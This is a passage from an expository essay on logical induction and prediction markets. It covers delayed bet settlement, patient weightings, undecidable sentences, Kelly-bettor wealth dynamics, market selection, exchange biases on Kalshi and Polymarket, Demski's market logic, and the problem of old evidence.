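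Garrabrant and colleagues use the same idea to choose among forecasters in their work on delayed coin tosses. Their algorithm compares two forecasters only on predictions where they disagree, and only if each such prediction came after the result of the previous one. This removes the gamblers' advantage because each coin counts at most once. If one forecaster makes the best possible predictions, the algorithm's predictions converge to them. The paper doesn't give a similar guarantee when the best available forecaster is good but falls short of the best possible predictions.

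The comparisons can be very far apart. Suppose the result of a prediction made on day *n* arrives on day 2^*n*. Starting on day 1, the algorithm can make comparisons on days 1, 2, 4, 16 and 65,536. The next comparison is on day 2^65,536, a number with almost 20,000 digits. The paper proves a bound on how long the algorithm takes to settle on the best forecaster, but the bound is based on repeating the delay in this way, and the paper acknowledges that it is extremely weak.

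### Limiting the stake while results are pending

A trader can place new bets before earlier ones settle if it limits the total amount it has at stake. Garrabrant and colleagues express this limit with patient weightings. For a deferral function *f*, a weighting is *f*-patient if, for some constant C, the weights from day *n* to day *f*(*n*) add up to at most C for every *n*. If the result of day *n*'s bet is known by day *f*(*n*), C limits how many shares can be awaiting results at once.

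The limit has to depend on the delay, because a rule chosen for one rate of growth in group size can fail for a faster one. Garrabrant and colleagues consider a simpler correction that weights the *n*th prediction in proportion to 1/*n*. If a trader bought 1/*n* of a share on day *n*, it would buy about 2.3 shares per group in the original example, however large the group. But if the *k*th group had 10^(10^*k*) sentences, the number of shares per group would again grow about tenfold from one group to the next.

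Patient weightings can be used to define the right price for the sentences about π. A list is pseudorandom with frequency 50% if the weighted share of true sentences approaches half under every patient weighting that an efficient program can compute from the price history. The program can choose which digits to bet on, but it can't stake more and more on a single digit. If the list is pseudorandom in this sense for at least one deferral function, the price of the *n*th sentence on day *n* converges to 50 cents.

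This result applies to each price on its own day, whereas the theorems about bias apply only to averages. It also allows the right probability to vary from one sentence to the next. For example, a list could alternate between claims that a digit is even, whose prices would converge to 50 cents, and claims that it is a 7, whose prices would converge to 10 cents.

Suppose the price of sentences about even digits kept falling to 45 cents. A trader could buy one share at a time at that price, waiting for each to settle before buying the next. In the long run about half of its shares would pay a dollar, so it would gain about 5 cents per share, or $50 on a thousand shares. It might lose money at first, but its losses would be limited because its long-run average gain per share is positive.

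The theorem assumes that no efficient program can predict the digits. The feedback theorem doesn't need this assumption, but it only covers sentences whose results arrive in time. If *f* allows longer delays, fewer weightings count as patient, so more lists pass the test for pseudorandomness. But the trader that enforces the right price then has to wait longer between bets, so mispricing can last longer.

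### Money in undecidable sentences

These theorems assume that every sentence eventually has a proof or a refutation. If a trader buys a share of an undecidable sentence for 50 cents, there is always a plausible world where the share is worthless, so the 50 cents stay at risk forever unless the trader resells or hedges the share.

If the price has risen to 60 cents, a trader that resells makes 10 cents in every world. If it has fallen to 30 cents, the trader can sell at a loss of 20 cents, or keep the share and wait for a better price. While it waits, it can't use the 30 cents elsewhere.

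Garrabrant and colleagues use resale and the return-on-investment lemma to prove a property they call preemptive learning. Suppose an efficient program writes out a list of sentences, decidable or not, and each will cost at least 60 cents on some day after it appears. Then, in the long run, the price of the *n*th sentence on day *n* must be at least about 60 cents. If it kept falling to 55, a trader could buy at 55 and eventually resell at 60. So traders can correct a price that is out of line with later prices, even if no proof ever arrives.

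Hedging means buying a bundle whose value doesn't depend on the undecidable part. Let A be an undecidable sentence, and let B be the claim that some remote digit of π is a 7. If B is true, neither "A and B" nor "not A, and B" can settle by itself. But one share of each is together worth a dollar if B is true and nothing if B is false, whether or not A is true, so the bundle settles as soon as the digit is known.

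The theorems on bias, feedback and pseudorandom lists also hold for bundles like this. If one digit in ten is a 7 and no efficient program can predict which, the two prices should add up to about 10 cents. The theorems don't determine how the 10 cents is divided between them, since that depends on the price of A.

An undecidable sentence has no result to compare its price with, so calibration can't determine that price. The price still has to be consistent with the prices of related sentences and stay away from $0 and $1 in the long run. This leaves a wide range, and different logical inductors may settle on different prices within it.

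### Betting on a game instead of a proof

*Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* proposes a different contract for sentences that observation could neither verify nor refute. If observation could verify a claim, a contract on it can pay a dollar once it is verified. If observation could only refute the claim, the contract can pay a dollar immediately, and the holder returns it if a refutation appears. Neither contract works for the claim that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, because no finite list of pairs would verify it and no finite search would refute it.

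Valuing the contract each day on the cases checked so far doesn't work either. For example, the claim that some whole number is at least as large as every whole number is false, but it is true of the first 10 numbers, the first 1,000 and every other finite range, so the contract would be valued at a dollar every day. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* proves that no computable rule for revaluing contracts can approach the right value for every sentence of arithmetic.

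The proposed contract gives its holder the right to play a game for a dollar. For the claim about primes, an opponent names some numbers, and the holder must then find a pair of primes beyond each of them. A calculation settles who wins. If the claim is true, the holder can win by searching until it finds the pairs. If the claim is false, the opponent can win by naming a number beyond the last pair.

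The paper's main theorem is that the price of a sentence converges to $1 if some program can win the holder's side against every opposing program. If some program can always win the other side, the price converges to $0. The price of the claim about primes therefore converges to the right value whether or not a proof exists.

This can differ from logical induction even for simple sentences. Suppose the axioms of Peano arithmetic are consistent. They can't prove their own consistency, so if a logical inductor learns only from their theorems, its price for the statement that they are consistent converges to less than $1. In the game, the opponent has to name a proof of a contradiction. No such proof exists, so the holder always wins and the price converges to $1.

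For other sentences, logical induction gives the stronger guarantee. One example is the statement that every program has a number *t* such that it either stops within *t* steps or never stops. This is a theorem, so a logical inductor's price for it converges to $1. But to be sure of winning the game, the holder would need a way to compute a large enough *t* for any program the opponent named, which would solve the halting problem. The opponent has no strategy that always wins either, because a suitable *t* exists for every program. The price of the contract still converges, but the theorem doesn't determine its limit.

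The game can also leave money tied up. In this market, a trader's gains count only once they are in cash, and players may pass while they work out their next move. The published proof doesn't cover an opponent that passes forever. Against such an opponent, the holder of a contract on the primes could have a winning strategy and never get to use it.

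## What do wealth limits do to prices in prediction markets?

In a prediction market, a trader's money limits how far that trader can move the price. The price can be close to the traders' average opinion or far from it, depending on how much of their money they stake. Over many rounds, money tends to flow to the traders with better records, but this depends on how they bet and takes longer if results arrive late.

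### One round with everything at stake

Suppose that traders want the highest expected profit, can't borrow, and take the price as given. A share costs 70 cents and pays a dollar if an event happens. A trader who thinks the event is 71% likely expects to gain on every share, so it spends its whole budget on them, just as a trader who is certain of the event does. Traders who think the event is less than 70% likely spend everything on the opposite share, which costs 30 cents and pays a dollar if the event doesn't happen.

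Each share in the event needs a matching share against it, since the two together cost a dollar and pay a dollar. If traders stake Y dollars on the event at price *p* and N dollars against it, they buy Y/*p* shares on one side and N/(1 − *p*) on the other. These numbers are equal only if

*p* = Y / (Y + N).

The price is therefore the fraction of the money that belongs to traders who think the price is too low. Manski (2004) derives this result in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, and also assumes that budgets are unrelated to beliefs, though not necessarily equal. Under that assumption, a price of 70 cents means that 70% of the traders think the event is more than 70% likely.

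This is consistent with a wide range of average beliefs. The average is lowest if the 70% are barely above the price and the other 30% consider the event impossible, which gives 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. It is highest if the 70% are certain and the other 30% are barely below the price, which gives 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.91. In general, at a price of *p*, the average lies between *p*² and 2*p* − *p*². This range is 50 percentage points wide at a price of 50 cents, but less than 10 points wide at 95 cents.

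Manski applies the formula to a contract on whether Saddam Hussein would be out of power by June 2003. The contract cost 75 cents in early October 2002, and researchers had read such prices as the market's probability of war. Under these assumptions, the price means that three quarters of the traders thought the probability was above 75%, but the average estimate across all traders could have been anything from about 56% to 94%.

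If traders learn from the price by moving their beliefs partway toward it, the price doesn't change, because no belief crosses it and the same traders buy and sell as before. If richer traders have different beliefs from poorer ones, the formula still holds when applied to dollars rather than traders, but the range then applies to the average belief weighted by money.

### One round with Kelly bettors

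Traders in this model stake everything even if they think the price is off by only a tenth of a cent. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, treat this as an extreme case and start instead with Kelly bettors, who maximise expected log wealth. At price *p*, a Kelly bettor with wealth *w* and belief *q* buys

*w* × (*q* − *p*) / (*p* × (1 − *p*)) shares,

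where a negative number means selling. The order grows in proportion to the gap between belief and price. The orders of all traders have to add up to zero, and *p* × (1 − *p*) is the same for everyone, so the values of *w* × (*q* − *p*) must add up to zero too. This happens only when the price is the average belief weighted by wealth. If wealth is unrelated to beliefs, the price is the plain average.

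The two models can give very different prices for the same beliefs. Suppose 100 traders have a dollar each, and 70 of them think an event is 72% likely while the other 30 think it is 2% likely. If they all stake everything, the price is 70 cents. If they are Kelly bettors, it is 51 cents, which is their average belief. At 70 cents, the optimistic Kelly bettors would see an advantage of only two points and stake about 7% of their money, while the pessimists would stake 97% of theirs, so the price would have to fall.

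Wolfers and Zitzewitz also calculate prices for traders who are bolder or more cautious than Kelly bettors. When beliefs are spread evenly over a range of 10 percentage points, the price is typically within a point of the average belief. The gap is larger if traders stake everything, and it grows as opinions diverge. Bolder traders push prices toward 50 cents, partly because those who bet against an unlikely event run out of money first. More cautious traders push prices toward $0 or $1.

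Their real example is the eve of the 2004 US presidential election, when a share in George W. Bush's re-election cost 55 cents and about 62% of people polled thought he was more likely to win than John Kerry. They try several distributions of beliefs and several attitudes to risk, and the average belief that fits both numbers is always close to 55%. This is fairly weak support for reading prices as average beliefs, because it assumes that traders' beliefs resembled the public's, and because the price was in the middle of the range, where their model has the smallest errors.

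### Combining small budgets

Many prediction markets use an automated market maker, which accepts any order and raises the price as traders buy. Under a common formula, the logarithmic market scoring rule, each halving of the gap between the price and $1 costs buyers the same amount. If the market maker's scale sets this amount at $6.93, a trader who thinks an event is 95% likely but has only $6.93 can raise the price only from 50 cents to 75. A second trader with the same belief and budget can then raise it to 87.5 cents.

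The two traders move the price to exactly where one trader with $13.86 would have. Devanur, Dudík and colleagues (2015), in *Budget Constraints in Prediction Markets*, call this property budget additivity and prove that it holds for a single yes-or-no question under any standard pricing formula. They also prove it for any collection of independent questions that are each priced by the logarithmic rule, which was the usual arrangement in the industry. In these cases, many poor traders who agree can have the same effect on prices as one rich trader.

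The property can fail when one event determines the payoffs of several contracts. An example from Devanur and colleagues has three possible outcomes and two contracts. Across the three outcomes, the first contract pays $0, $1.80 and $6.00, and the second pays $0, $0 and $4.20. The prices start at $2.70 and $0.90, and every trader thinks the right prices are $2.70 and $1.80. The market maker uses a quadratic formula that raises a contract's price by $1 for each unit bought.

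One trader with a budget of $1.215 can correct the prices by buying 0.9 units of the second contract. Three traders with the same total budget can't:

| Trader | Budget | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 | Prices afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $0.090 | +$0.45 | −$0.09 | −$0.09 | $2.40, $1.20 |
| Second | $0.560 | −$0.56 | −$0.56 | +$1.12 | $2.40, $1.60 |
| Third | $0.565 | −$0.565 | −$0.28 | +$0.82 | $2.56, $1.71 |
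| All three together | $1.215 | −$0.675 | −$0.93 | +$1.85 | $2.56, $1.71 |
| One trader alone | $1.215 | −$1.215 | −$1.215 | +$2.565 | $2.70, $1.80 |

The three traders together lose at most 93 cents, so about 28 cents of their money is never at risk. The first trader would be 45 cents ahead in outcome 1, but the other two can't use that gain to cover their own losses there. A single trader who held all three portfolios could use it, and would spend the remaining 28 cents moving the prices the rest of the way.

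The first trader also moves the price of the first contract from $2.70 to $2.40, although everyone agrees that $2.70 was right. Because it has only 9 cents to lose, it does best by selling some of the first contract to limit its loss on the second. Lance Fortnow and Rahul Sami had already proved in *Multi-outcome and Multidimensional Market Scoring Rules* (2012) that budget-limited traders don't always move prices toward their beliefs.

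Budget additivity depends on the pricing formula. Devanur and colleagues show that the same example would be budget additive under a logarithmic formula. Prices can still converge when budgets are small if traders get many turns. In the experiments in *Smooth Quadratic Prediction Markets*, prices converged whatever the traders' budgets were, at a speed proportional to the budget.

### How Kelly bettors' wealth follows Bayes' rule

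When the same traders bet repeatedly, each result changes how much money they have for the next round. A Kelly bettor with belief *q* above the price *p* stakes the fraction (*q* − *p*)/(1 − *p*) of its wealth. If the event happens, each dollar staked turns into 1/*p* dollars, and the bettor's wealth changes from *w* to

*w* × *q*/*p*.

If the event doesn't happen, the bettor has *w* × (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*) left. The same two formulas hold for a trader who bets against the event. As Beygelzimer and colleagues point out, wealth therefore follows Bayes' rule, because *q* is the probability of the event if the trader is right and the price *p* is its overall probability.

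Suppose two Kelly bettors have 50 cents each and beliefs of 90% and 30%, so the price is 60 cents:

| | Belief 90% | Belief 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Fraction of wealth staked | 75% | 50% |
| Stake | $0.375 on the event | $0.25 against it |
| Shares bought | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| Wealth if the event happens | $0.75 | $0.25 |
| Wealth if it doesn't | $0.125 | $0.875 |

In the next round the price is 75 cents if the event happened and 37.5 cents if it didn't, although neither trader has changed its mind.

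Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated 100 Kelly bettors who started with equal wealth and random fixed beliefs, and who bet repeatedly on an event with a true probability of 50%. In one run, the event happened in 10 of the first 15 rounds. Traders whose beliefs were near two thirds then held most of the money, and the distribution of wealth matched the beliefs of a Bayesian reasoner who had started with no idea of the probability and seen the same 15 results. Over 150 rounds, the price stayed very close to the observed frequency of the event.

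### A limit on the market's total error

The wealth formula also limits how much worse the price can be than the best trader's forecasts, as measured by log loss. Log loss is a penalty of ln(1/*x*) for a forecast that gave probability *x* to what happened, so it is 0.01 for a probability of 99%, 0.69 for 50% and 4.6 for 1%.

In each round, a trader's wealth is multiplied by the probability it gave to the actual result, divided by the probability the price gave to it. Let L be the total log loss of the prices so far, Lᵢ the total for trader *i*, and wᵢ the trader's initial share of the money. The trader's share is now wᵢ × e^(L − Lᵢ). Nobody can own more than all the money, so this is at most 1, and therefore

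L ≤ Lᵢ + ln(1/wᵢ).

If the best trader started with 1% of the money, the prices' total loss is at most 4.6 higher than that trader's, however many rounds there have been. If that trader started with one millionth of the money, the limit is 13.8. The limit holds however the results come about, even if an opponent chooses them.

The profit ceiling in logical induction has a similar proof. With Kelly bettors, the bound depends on the starting share only through its logarithm, because they always reinvest their winnings.

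Like the profit ceiling, this limit applies to the total error and doesn't restrict when the errors occur. It also compares the price with the best trader, who may be badly wrong. If a market's only two traders put the probability of an event at 10% and 20%, the price can never rise above 20 cents, however often the event happens.

### Betting less than the full Kelly amount

Many gamblers stake only a fixed fraction *c* of the Kelly amount because they find full Kelly betting too risky. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that a fractional Kelly bettor acts exactly like a full Kelly bettor with the belief

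*c* × *q* + (1 − *c*) × *p*,

so the fraction works as a measure of the trader's confidence in its own opinion relative to the market's. The price is then an average weighted by wealth times confidence.

If both traders in the earlier example bet half the Kelly amount, the price is still 60 cents. But the trader with the 90% belief bets as if it believed 75%, and if the event happens, it has 62.5 cents afterward instead of 75. So money moves to the better forecaster more slowly. The argument for the log-loss bound still works, but the extra term becomes ln(1/wᵢ)/*c*. For a trader that has 1% of the money and bets a fifth of the Kelly amount (*c* = 0.2), the term is 23 instead of 4.6.

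Beygelzimer and colleagues repeated their simulation with 100 traders who each bet a fifth of the Kelly amount. The price kept reacting to recent results instead of settling at the observed frequency. It closely followed a running frequency in which each round counted 4% less than the one after it. Wealth was also spread much more evenly across the traders than it would be under Bayes' rule.

A trader could also learn the right fraction from experience by treating itself and the market as two forecasters, starting each with a weight of one half, and shifting weight toward the one with the better record. By the same log-loss bound, it would lose at most half its wealth, since following the market's price loses no money.

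### When money reaches the accurate traders

The economist Paul Cootner argued in 1964 that traders who forecast stock prices better than average would accumulate wealth, and that their forecasts would then have more influence on prices. Economists call this the market selection hypothesis. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) surveys the attempts to prove it. The results depend on what the traders do with their money.

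In a 1992 model where all traders save the same fraction of their wealth, a trader who maximises expected log wealth using the true probabilities ends up with all the wealth. If nobody bets this way, the winner need not be the most accurate trader. For instance, a trader who knows that an event has a 60% chance can still lose to a less accurate rival if it stakes all its wealth each time the price is 50 cents. It has only a 0.6% chance of surviving ten such bets.

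In *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?* (Sandroni, 2000), traders choose how much to save. If they all discount the future at the same rate, those who predict accurately prosper and drive out the others. *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) extends this result to a broad class of economies with complete markets, where people can trade on every possible future event. In these economies, whether a trader survives depends only on its beliefs and how much it discounts the future, not on its attitude to risk.

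This happens because traders with different fixed beliefs disagree completely about the long run. A trader who is sure that a coin lands heads 60% of the time gives zero probability to an endless sequence of flips having 50% heads. That trader will sell everything it would own in that case to a trader who believes the coin is fair. If the coin is fair, the buyer ends up with all the wealth.

In incomplete markets, this kind of trade may not be available, and the accurate traders can lose. Blume and Easley describe a case where overly optimistic traders bid up the price of an asset. The rational traders' best response is to spend more now and save less, but this shrinks their wealth until they no longer affect prices.

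Traders inside a reasoner can spend their money only on bets, so the results about saving don't transfer directly. Kets, Pennock and colleagues study a closer model in *Betting Strategies, Market Selection, and the Wisdom of Crowds*. Their traders have fixed beliefs, follow fixed betting rules and never consume anything. In each round they bet on an event that always has the same probability, which they never learn.

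Suppose the true probability is 60% and two full Kelly bettors believe it is 30% and 80%. Kets and colleagues prove that the trader with the lower average log loss, here the one who believes 80%, ends up with practically all the money. The price then converges to 80 cents, which is 20 points too high. This is consistent with the log-loss bound, since the price ends up as good as the best trader's forecast.

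A mixture of the two beliefs would give a more accurate price. If the 30% trader kept 40% of the money, the price would be exactly 60 cents. Kets and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations of 100,000 rounds each and found that when both traders bet only 1% of the Kelly amount, both survived and the average price was close to the true probability. They conjectured that the average price would converge to the true probability as the bets shrink toward zero. But they also proved that if both beliefs are on the same side of the true probability, the trader whose belief is closer ends up with all the money, however small the bets.

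Bottazzi and Giachini (2016), in *Far from the Madding Crowd*, confirm the conjecture about very small bets but reject the broader claim that the surviving crowd makes the price accurate. They repeated the experiment in a million independent runs for each of several true probabilities and found a small but persistent bias in many cases, even at 1% of the Kelly amount. The earlier study had averaged over successive prices, which are strongly correlated, and its confidence intervals were too wide to reveal the bias. *Automated and Distributed Statistical Analysis of Economic Agent-Based Models* (2021) repeated the analysis and, for the same reason, also reached a qualitatively different conclusion from the earlier study.

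The bias is much larger when traders bet a quarter or half of the Kelly amount, as real gamblers do. Bottazzi and Giachini report a case where the true probability is 20%, the traders' beliefs are 10% and 32%, and both bet 96% of the Kelly amount. The average price is 31.9 cents, which is further from the truth than the 10% trader's belief. If both traders survive, the average price always has a lower expected log loss than either trader's belief. But the price on a given day can be far from that average, because it keeps moving across almost the whole range between the two beliefs.

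If one trader copies the last price and its rival has a fixed belief, the price moves steadily toward the rival's belief, even if the copier started out knowing the true probability.

Small bets therefore preserve a useful mix of opinions, but they slow down learning. At 1% of the Kelly amount, the extra term in the log-loss bound is 460 for a trader with 1% of the money. Adding traders is another way to get an accurate price. The 100 full Kelly bettors in the earlier simulation had beliefs spread between zero and 100%, so at least one was probably close to the truth, and the price could follow the observed frequency. Each started with less money, but this adds only the logarithm of the number of traders to the bound.

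### What late results do to the bound

The log-loss bound assumes that each bet settles before the next one. If every result arrives D rounds late, a simple solution is to use D + 1 separate markets in turn, so that each market's last bet settles before its next one. Each market has its own bound, and the extra terms add up to (D + 1) × ln(1/wᵢ). With a delay of 99 rounds and a trader who starts with 1% of the money in every market, the total is 460 instead of 4.6.

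Research on online learning has found the same kind of penalty. The standard guarantee limits a forecaster's regret over T rounds to an amount proportional to √T. According to *Adaptive Hedging under Delayed Feedback* (2019), a fixed delay of D rounds raises this to √(T × (1 + D)), and no method can do better in the worst case. A delay of 99 rounds makes the limit ten times higher.

Delay is worst when an opponent chooses the results. *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) finds that delay then multiplies the regret, but only adds to it if the results are random draws from fixed probabilities. A hundred pending independent draws contain a hundred separate pieces of evidence, so the forecaster only has to get through the initial wait. An opponent can ask what amounts to the same question a hundred times before revealing the answer, as with the million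 sentences about a single digit of π.

Splitting one market into a hundred smaller ones also splits the money, so only a hundredth of it is available for each question. A trader in logical induction faces a similar restriction while its capital is locked up in unsettled bets. Mathematical claims may have no fixed D, in which case these bounds don't apply.

### Evidence from real exchanges

Public exchanges show how prices behave when people bet real money and wait for results. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026), the largest study here, covers more than 300,000 contracts on Kalshi, which in 2021 became the first federally licensed prediction market in the United States. Prices were informative and became more accurate as the closing date approached. But cheap contracts won far less often than buyers needed to break even after fees, while expensive ones won more often than needed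 and earned small profits. Buyers of contracts under 10 cents lost a very large part of their money on average, according to Whelan's summary of the study.

Researchers first noticed this pattern in horse racing and call it the favorite-longshot bias. It means that prices are too close to 50 cents. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026), a study of Kalshi and a second exchange, Polymarket, finds that the bias is stronger when contracts still have a long time to run, in every subject area it covers. It measures the bias by a slope *b*, which can be read as a correction to the odds:

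true odds = (odds implied by the price)^*b*.

A slope of 1 means that prices need no correction, and a higher slope means they are too close to 50 cents. For political contracts a week before settlement, the slope implies that events priced at 70 cents happen about 83% of the time, so a reasoner who treated the price as a probability would underestimate it by about 13 points.

*Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* also compares trades of different sizes. In political markets on Kalshi, the slope is 1.19 for trades of a single contract and 1.74 for trades of more than 100. By the formula, a price of 70 cents implies a probability of about 73% in the small trades and 81% in the large ones. If money had flowed to the best forecasters and they placed the largest orders, one might expect the large trades to be better calibrated than the small ones. This evidence is only suggestive, because the size of a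 trade doesn't show how much money the trader has, and a rich trader can split an order into small pieces.

Markets with these biases can still forecast well overall. *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026) notes that election markets have beaten opinion polls over long horizons but may still have large errors at very low and very high prices. It also cites an earlier finding by Lionel Page and Robert Clemen that calibration depends on both the price and the time left until settlement.

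Limited wealth could partly explain why unlikely events are overpriced. Someone who sells a share at 5 cents has to put up 95 cents to cover the possible $1 payout. If the event has a 1% probability and the contract settles in a year, the seller expects to end up with 99 cents, a return of about 4.2%. If the same money could earn 5% elsewhere, even a trader who knows the right probability has no reason to correct the price. The trade would be very attractive if the contract settled the next day, which fits the finding that the bias is worse for distant events.

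Other explanations also fit. Some people enjoy betting on longshots, as racetracks and lotteries show, and the balance between informed and noise trading changes as news arrives. The exchange data combine these effects. To isolate the cost of tied-up money, a study would have to compare similar contracts that do and don't pay interest on traders' stakes.

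## How much wealth should a new theory start with?

In a market of Kelly bettors, a trader's starting share of the money has the same effect as a prior probability in Bayes' rule. A reasoner that keeps adding traders therefore has to choose something like a prior for each newcomer. It can't give them all the same amount, because the total for infinitely many traders would be infinite.

Starting wealth is only roughly comparable to a prior. Bayesian hypotheses exclude each other and each assigns a probability to every possible observation, whereas a trader can bet on just a few questions, and several traders can be right at once. A starting share of 1% therefore determines how much evidence the trader needs before its bets matter, rather than the probability that it is right.

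### Place in a list or simplicity

In the algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues, the *k*th trader on the list has a total weight of 2^(−k) and makes no trades before day *k*. One natural way to order the list is by program length, shortest first. This resembles Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that considers every computable hypothesis and gives shorter ones a higher prior.

However, weights based on place in the list fall much faster than a simplicity prior needs to. If every string of bits counts as a program, the ten-bit programs fill places 1,023 to 2,046, so each has a weight of at most 2^(−1,023). Weights of 4^(−L) for each L-bit program also add up to 1, and they give each ten-bit program about one millionth. If Kelly bettors started with these shares, the extra term in the log-loss bound for a ten-bit program would be at least 709 with weights based on place and 13.9 with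 weights based on length.

The proof that no efficient trader can exploit the market would work with either set of weights, since it requires only that the weights be positive and computable and that the total budget be finite. So the logical induction criterion gives no reason to prefer one set of weights over another, although the choice could greatly change how long a good trader takes to affect prices.

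### Newcomers in Demski's market

Abram Demski described a different market in a series of posts in November 2025, including *Market Logic II* and *Market Truth*. On day *n*, the market has *n* goods, each with a price between zero and $1, and trader *n* arrives with 2^(−n−1) dollars. The first trader brings 25 cents, the second brings 12.5 cents, and each later trader brings half as much as the one before.

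The model also limits the total amount of money to $1. Traders can keep arriving with new money without breaking this limit, because the amounts shrink so quickly that they never add up to more than 50 cents. A reader asked whether the two conflict, and that objection is stronger for the other goods that newcomers can bring. Unless the quantities of those goods are limited too, the traders' combined net worth could exceed a dollar.

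Halving the amount each day makes it very hard for a late theory to catch up. A gentler rule would give trader *n* 1/(*n* × (*n* + 1)) dollars to start with and still keep the total below $1. The table shows how many times a newcomer would have to double its money to reach 25 cents.

| Day of arrival | Start under halving | Doublings needed | Start under the gentler rule | Doublings needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
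| 10 | $1/2,048 | 9 | $1/110 | 5 |
| 30 | about $1/2,100,000,000 | 29 | $1/930 | 8 |
| 1,000 | $1/2^1,001 | 999 | $1/1,001,000 | 18 |

Under the halving rule, a theory must double its wealth one more time to make up for each day of delay. A simplicity prior doesn't penalize delay, because a theory's length doesn't depend on when somebody thinks of it.

### Collateral for short positions

A trader that sells a share it doesn't own may have to buy one back later at a higher price. In Demski's market, it must therefore hold $1 in cash, the highest possible price, for each share it has sold this way. This collateral rule plays the same role as Budgeter in logical induction.

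Suppose Alice has 70 cents and wants to buy a good, while Bob has 30 cents and wants to bet against it. The market maker sets the price at 70 cents, and Alice buys one share. If that were the only trade, the market maker could lose 30 cents, because the price might rise to $1 before Alice sold. But Bob also sells a share for 70 cents, so the market maker breaks even at any price. The sale brings Bob's cash to $1, exactly what he needs as collateral. If the price then falls to 50 cents, Alice has lost 20 cents. Bob can buy back his share for 50 cents and keep the other 50, a gain of 20 cents.

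Manski's formula for traders who stake everything also gives this price, since 70% of the money is on Alice's side. Starting wealth directly determines the price here. If Bob had also started with 70 cents, the price would have been 50 cents.

The collateral rule is stricter than a budget measured in plausible worlds because it doesn't count one holding as cover for another. In the earlier example, A and B can't both be true, and a trader buys "A or B" for 60 cents and sells one share each of A and B for 70 cents in total. In logical induction, this trade needs no budget. Under the collateral rule, the trader needs $2 in cash for the two shares it has sold. The trade brings in 10 cents, so the trader must already have $1.90, which is more than all the cash in the market. With 19 cents, it could make a tenth of the trade and gain one cent.

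*Market Logic II* then defines contracts that work like logical operations. A short position together with its collateral is worth $1 minus the price of the good, which corresponds to "not". Another contract pays out whichever of two goods has the higher price, which is one version of "or". If a good costs 70 cents, the contract for "this good or its negation" is also worth 70 cents. It is worth $1 only if the good's price is $0 or $1. Demski wants the market to leave open whether every bet will eventually settle, whereas logical induction requires each sentence to be either true or false in every plausible world.

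### Evidence as a very wealthy trader

Like Hobson, Demski considers treating the deductive process as a trader with unlimited money. Once it has proved a sentence, it offers to buy any number of shares at $1, and the price stays there. On this view, evidence and hypotheses differ in degree. A hypothesis tries to make money by predicting later prices, while a source of evidence spends money to make prices match what it has observed.

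A source of evidence with a finite budget could eventually run out of money, which *Market Truth* argues would make little sense for something like a camera on a robot. The paper therefore uses hyperreal numbers, which include infinite quantities of different sizes, to give such sources infinite wealth compared with the other traders. A more trusted source could have a larger infinite budget than a less trusted one. This also suggests an answer to the earlier problem of two opposing infinite orders, because two infinite hyperreal numbers have a definite ratio, which can determine the price.

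A source with infinite wealth does no damage if it never reverses a decision. The deductive process moves money from traders who bet against a theorem to those who bet on it, and never reverses that decision. If it kept switching, other traders could repeatedly buy shares for nothing one day and sell them for $1 the next.

A proof checker meets this condition more easily than a camera, which can malfunction. Suppose a camera has 99 cents and stakes all of it on the claim that a light is red, while other traders stake one cent against it, so the price is 99 cents. If the claim is false, the camera loses everything, and its next report has no effect on prices. That penalty is too harsh for a single error, but a camera with infinite wealth would still have all its influence after a thousand errors. Demski's ranking of infinities helps only when a more trusted source also checks the same claim.

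### Old evidence

General relativity explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for decades. Most people would count this in the theory's favour. But a Bayesian who already knows about the oddity gives it a probability of 1, so it seems unable to raise the theory's probability. Philosophers call this the problem of old evidence.

Defenders of Solomonoff induction reply that an ideal reasoner would have considered the theory from the beginning, so a limited reasoner that thinks of it later should multiply the theory's prior by the probability the theory would have given to all the evidence so far. On this view, it makes no difference whether the evidence came before or after the theory.

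A market gives a new trader no credit for explaining known results. A share in a known fact already costs $1, so the trader can't make money by predicting it. Suppose the market priced each of 25 results at 50 cents, and all of them happened. A Kelly bettor then arrives with one millionth of the money and a theory that would have given each result a probability of 90%. The old results add nothing to the bettor's wealth, so it would need a similar run of new results to gain much influence.

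The old prices overstate how much a new trader would have earned from past results, because its own bets would have raised those prices as it grew richer. At the old prices, each result would have multiplied its wealth by 1.8, so 25 results would have multiplied it by about 2.4 million and left it with 2.4 times all the money in the market. If the other traders had stuck to 50%, it would actually have ended up with about 71% of the money. To find the right figure in general, the reasoner would have to rerun the whole market for each newcomer, including all the other traders' responses.

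### Subsidies and theories fitted to the past

A good reason not to give full credit for old results is that people can design theories to fit them. Someone who explains every move in the stock market the day after it happens deserves no credit for foresight. In the example, a "theory" that lists the 25 results would have doubled its money each time and outperformed the real theory.

Solomonoff induction uses the prior to keep a theory from gaining credit by listing known results. Listing 25 yes-or-no results takes about 25 extra bits, and each bit halves the prior, so the penalty cancels the gain from getting those results right. But nobody can count the bits in a scientific theory that exists partly in people's heads. Even a theory with precise equations needs further assumptions before it predicts anything, and those can hide a lot of complexity. Scientists usually compromise by giving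 some credit for explaining known facts and more for successful predictions.

One proposal for markets makes a similar compromise, in which the reasoner subsidises a new trader according to how well it would have done in the past, scaled by the probability that its proposer could have picked it out in advance. Suppose there are 1,024 theories, one for each possible sequence of ten coin tosses, and someone sees the tosses and then proposes the theory that fits. That theory would have turned $1 into $1,024. Multiplying by the 1/1,024 probability of choosing it beforehand brings this back to $1, so the theory gains nothing from its perfect record.

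The scaling doesn't help if someone has arranged the evidence to favour a simple theory. A Ponzi scheme might report a 20% return every year. The theory that it will always pay 20% is simple, fits every report and was easy to propose years ago, so it would earn a large subsidy. Traders who know how such schemes end could take the theory's money, but perhaps only after the reasoner has invested in the scheme. The probability in the scaling rule is also a weak point. No bet tests it if the reasoner supplies it, and if traders bet on it instead, it's hard to say what would settle their bets.

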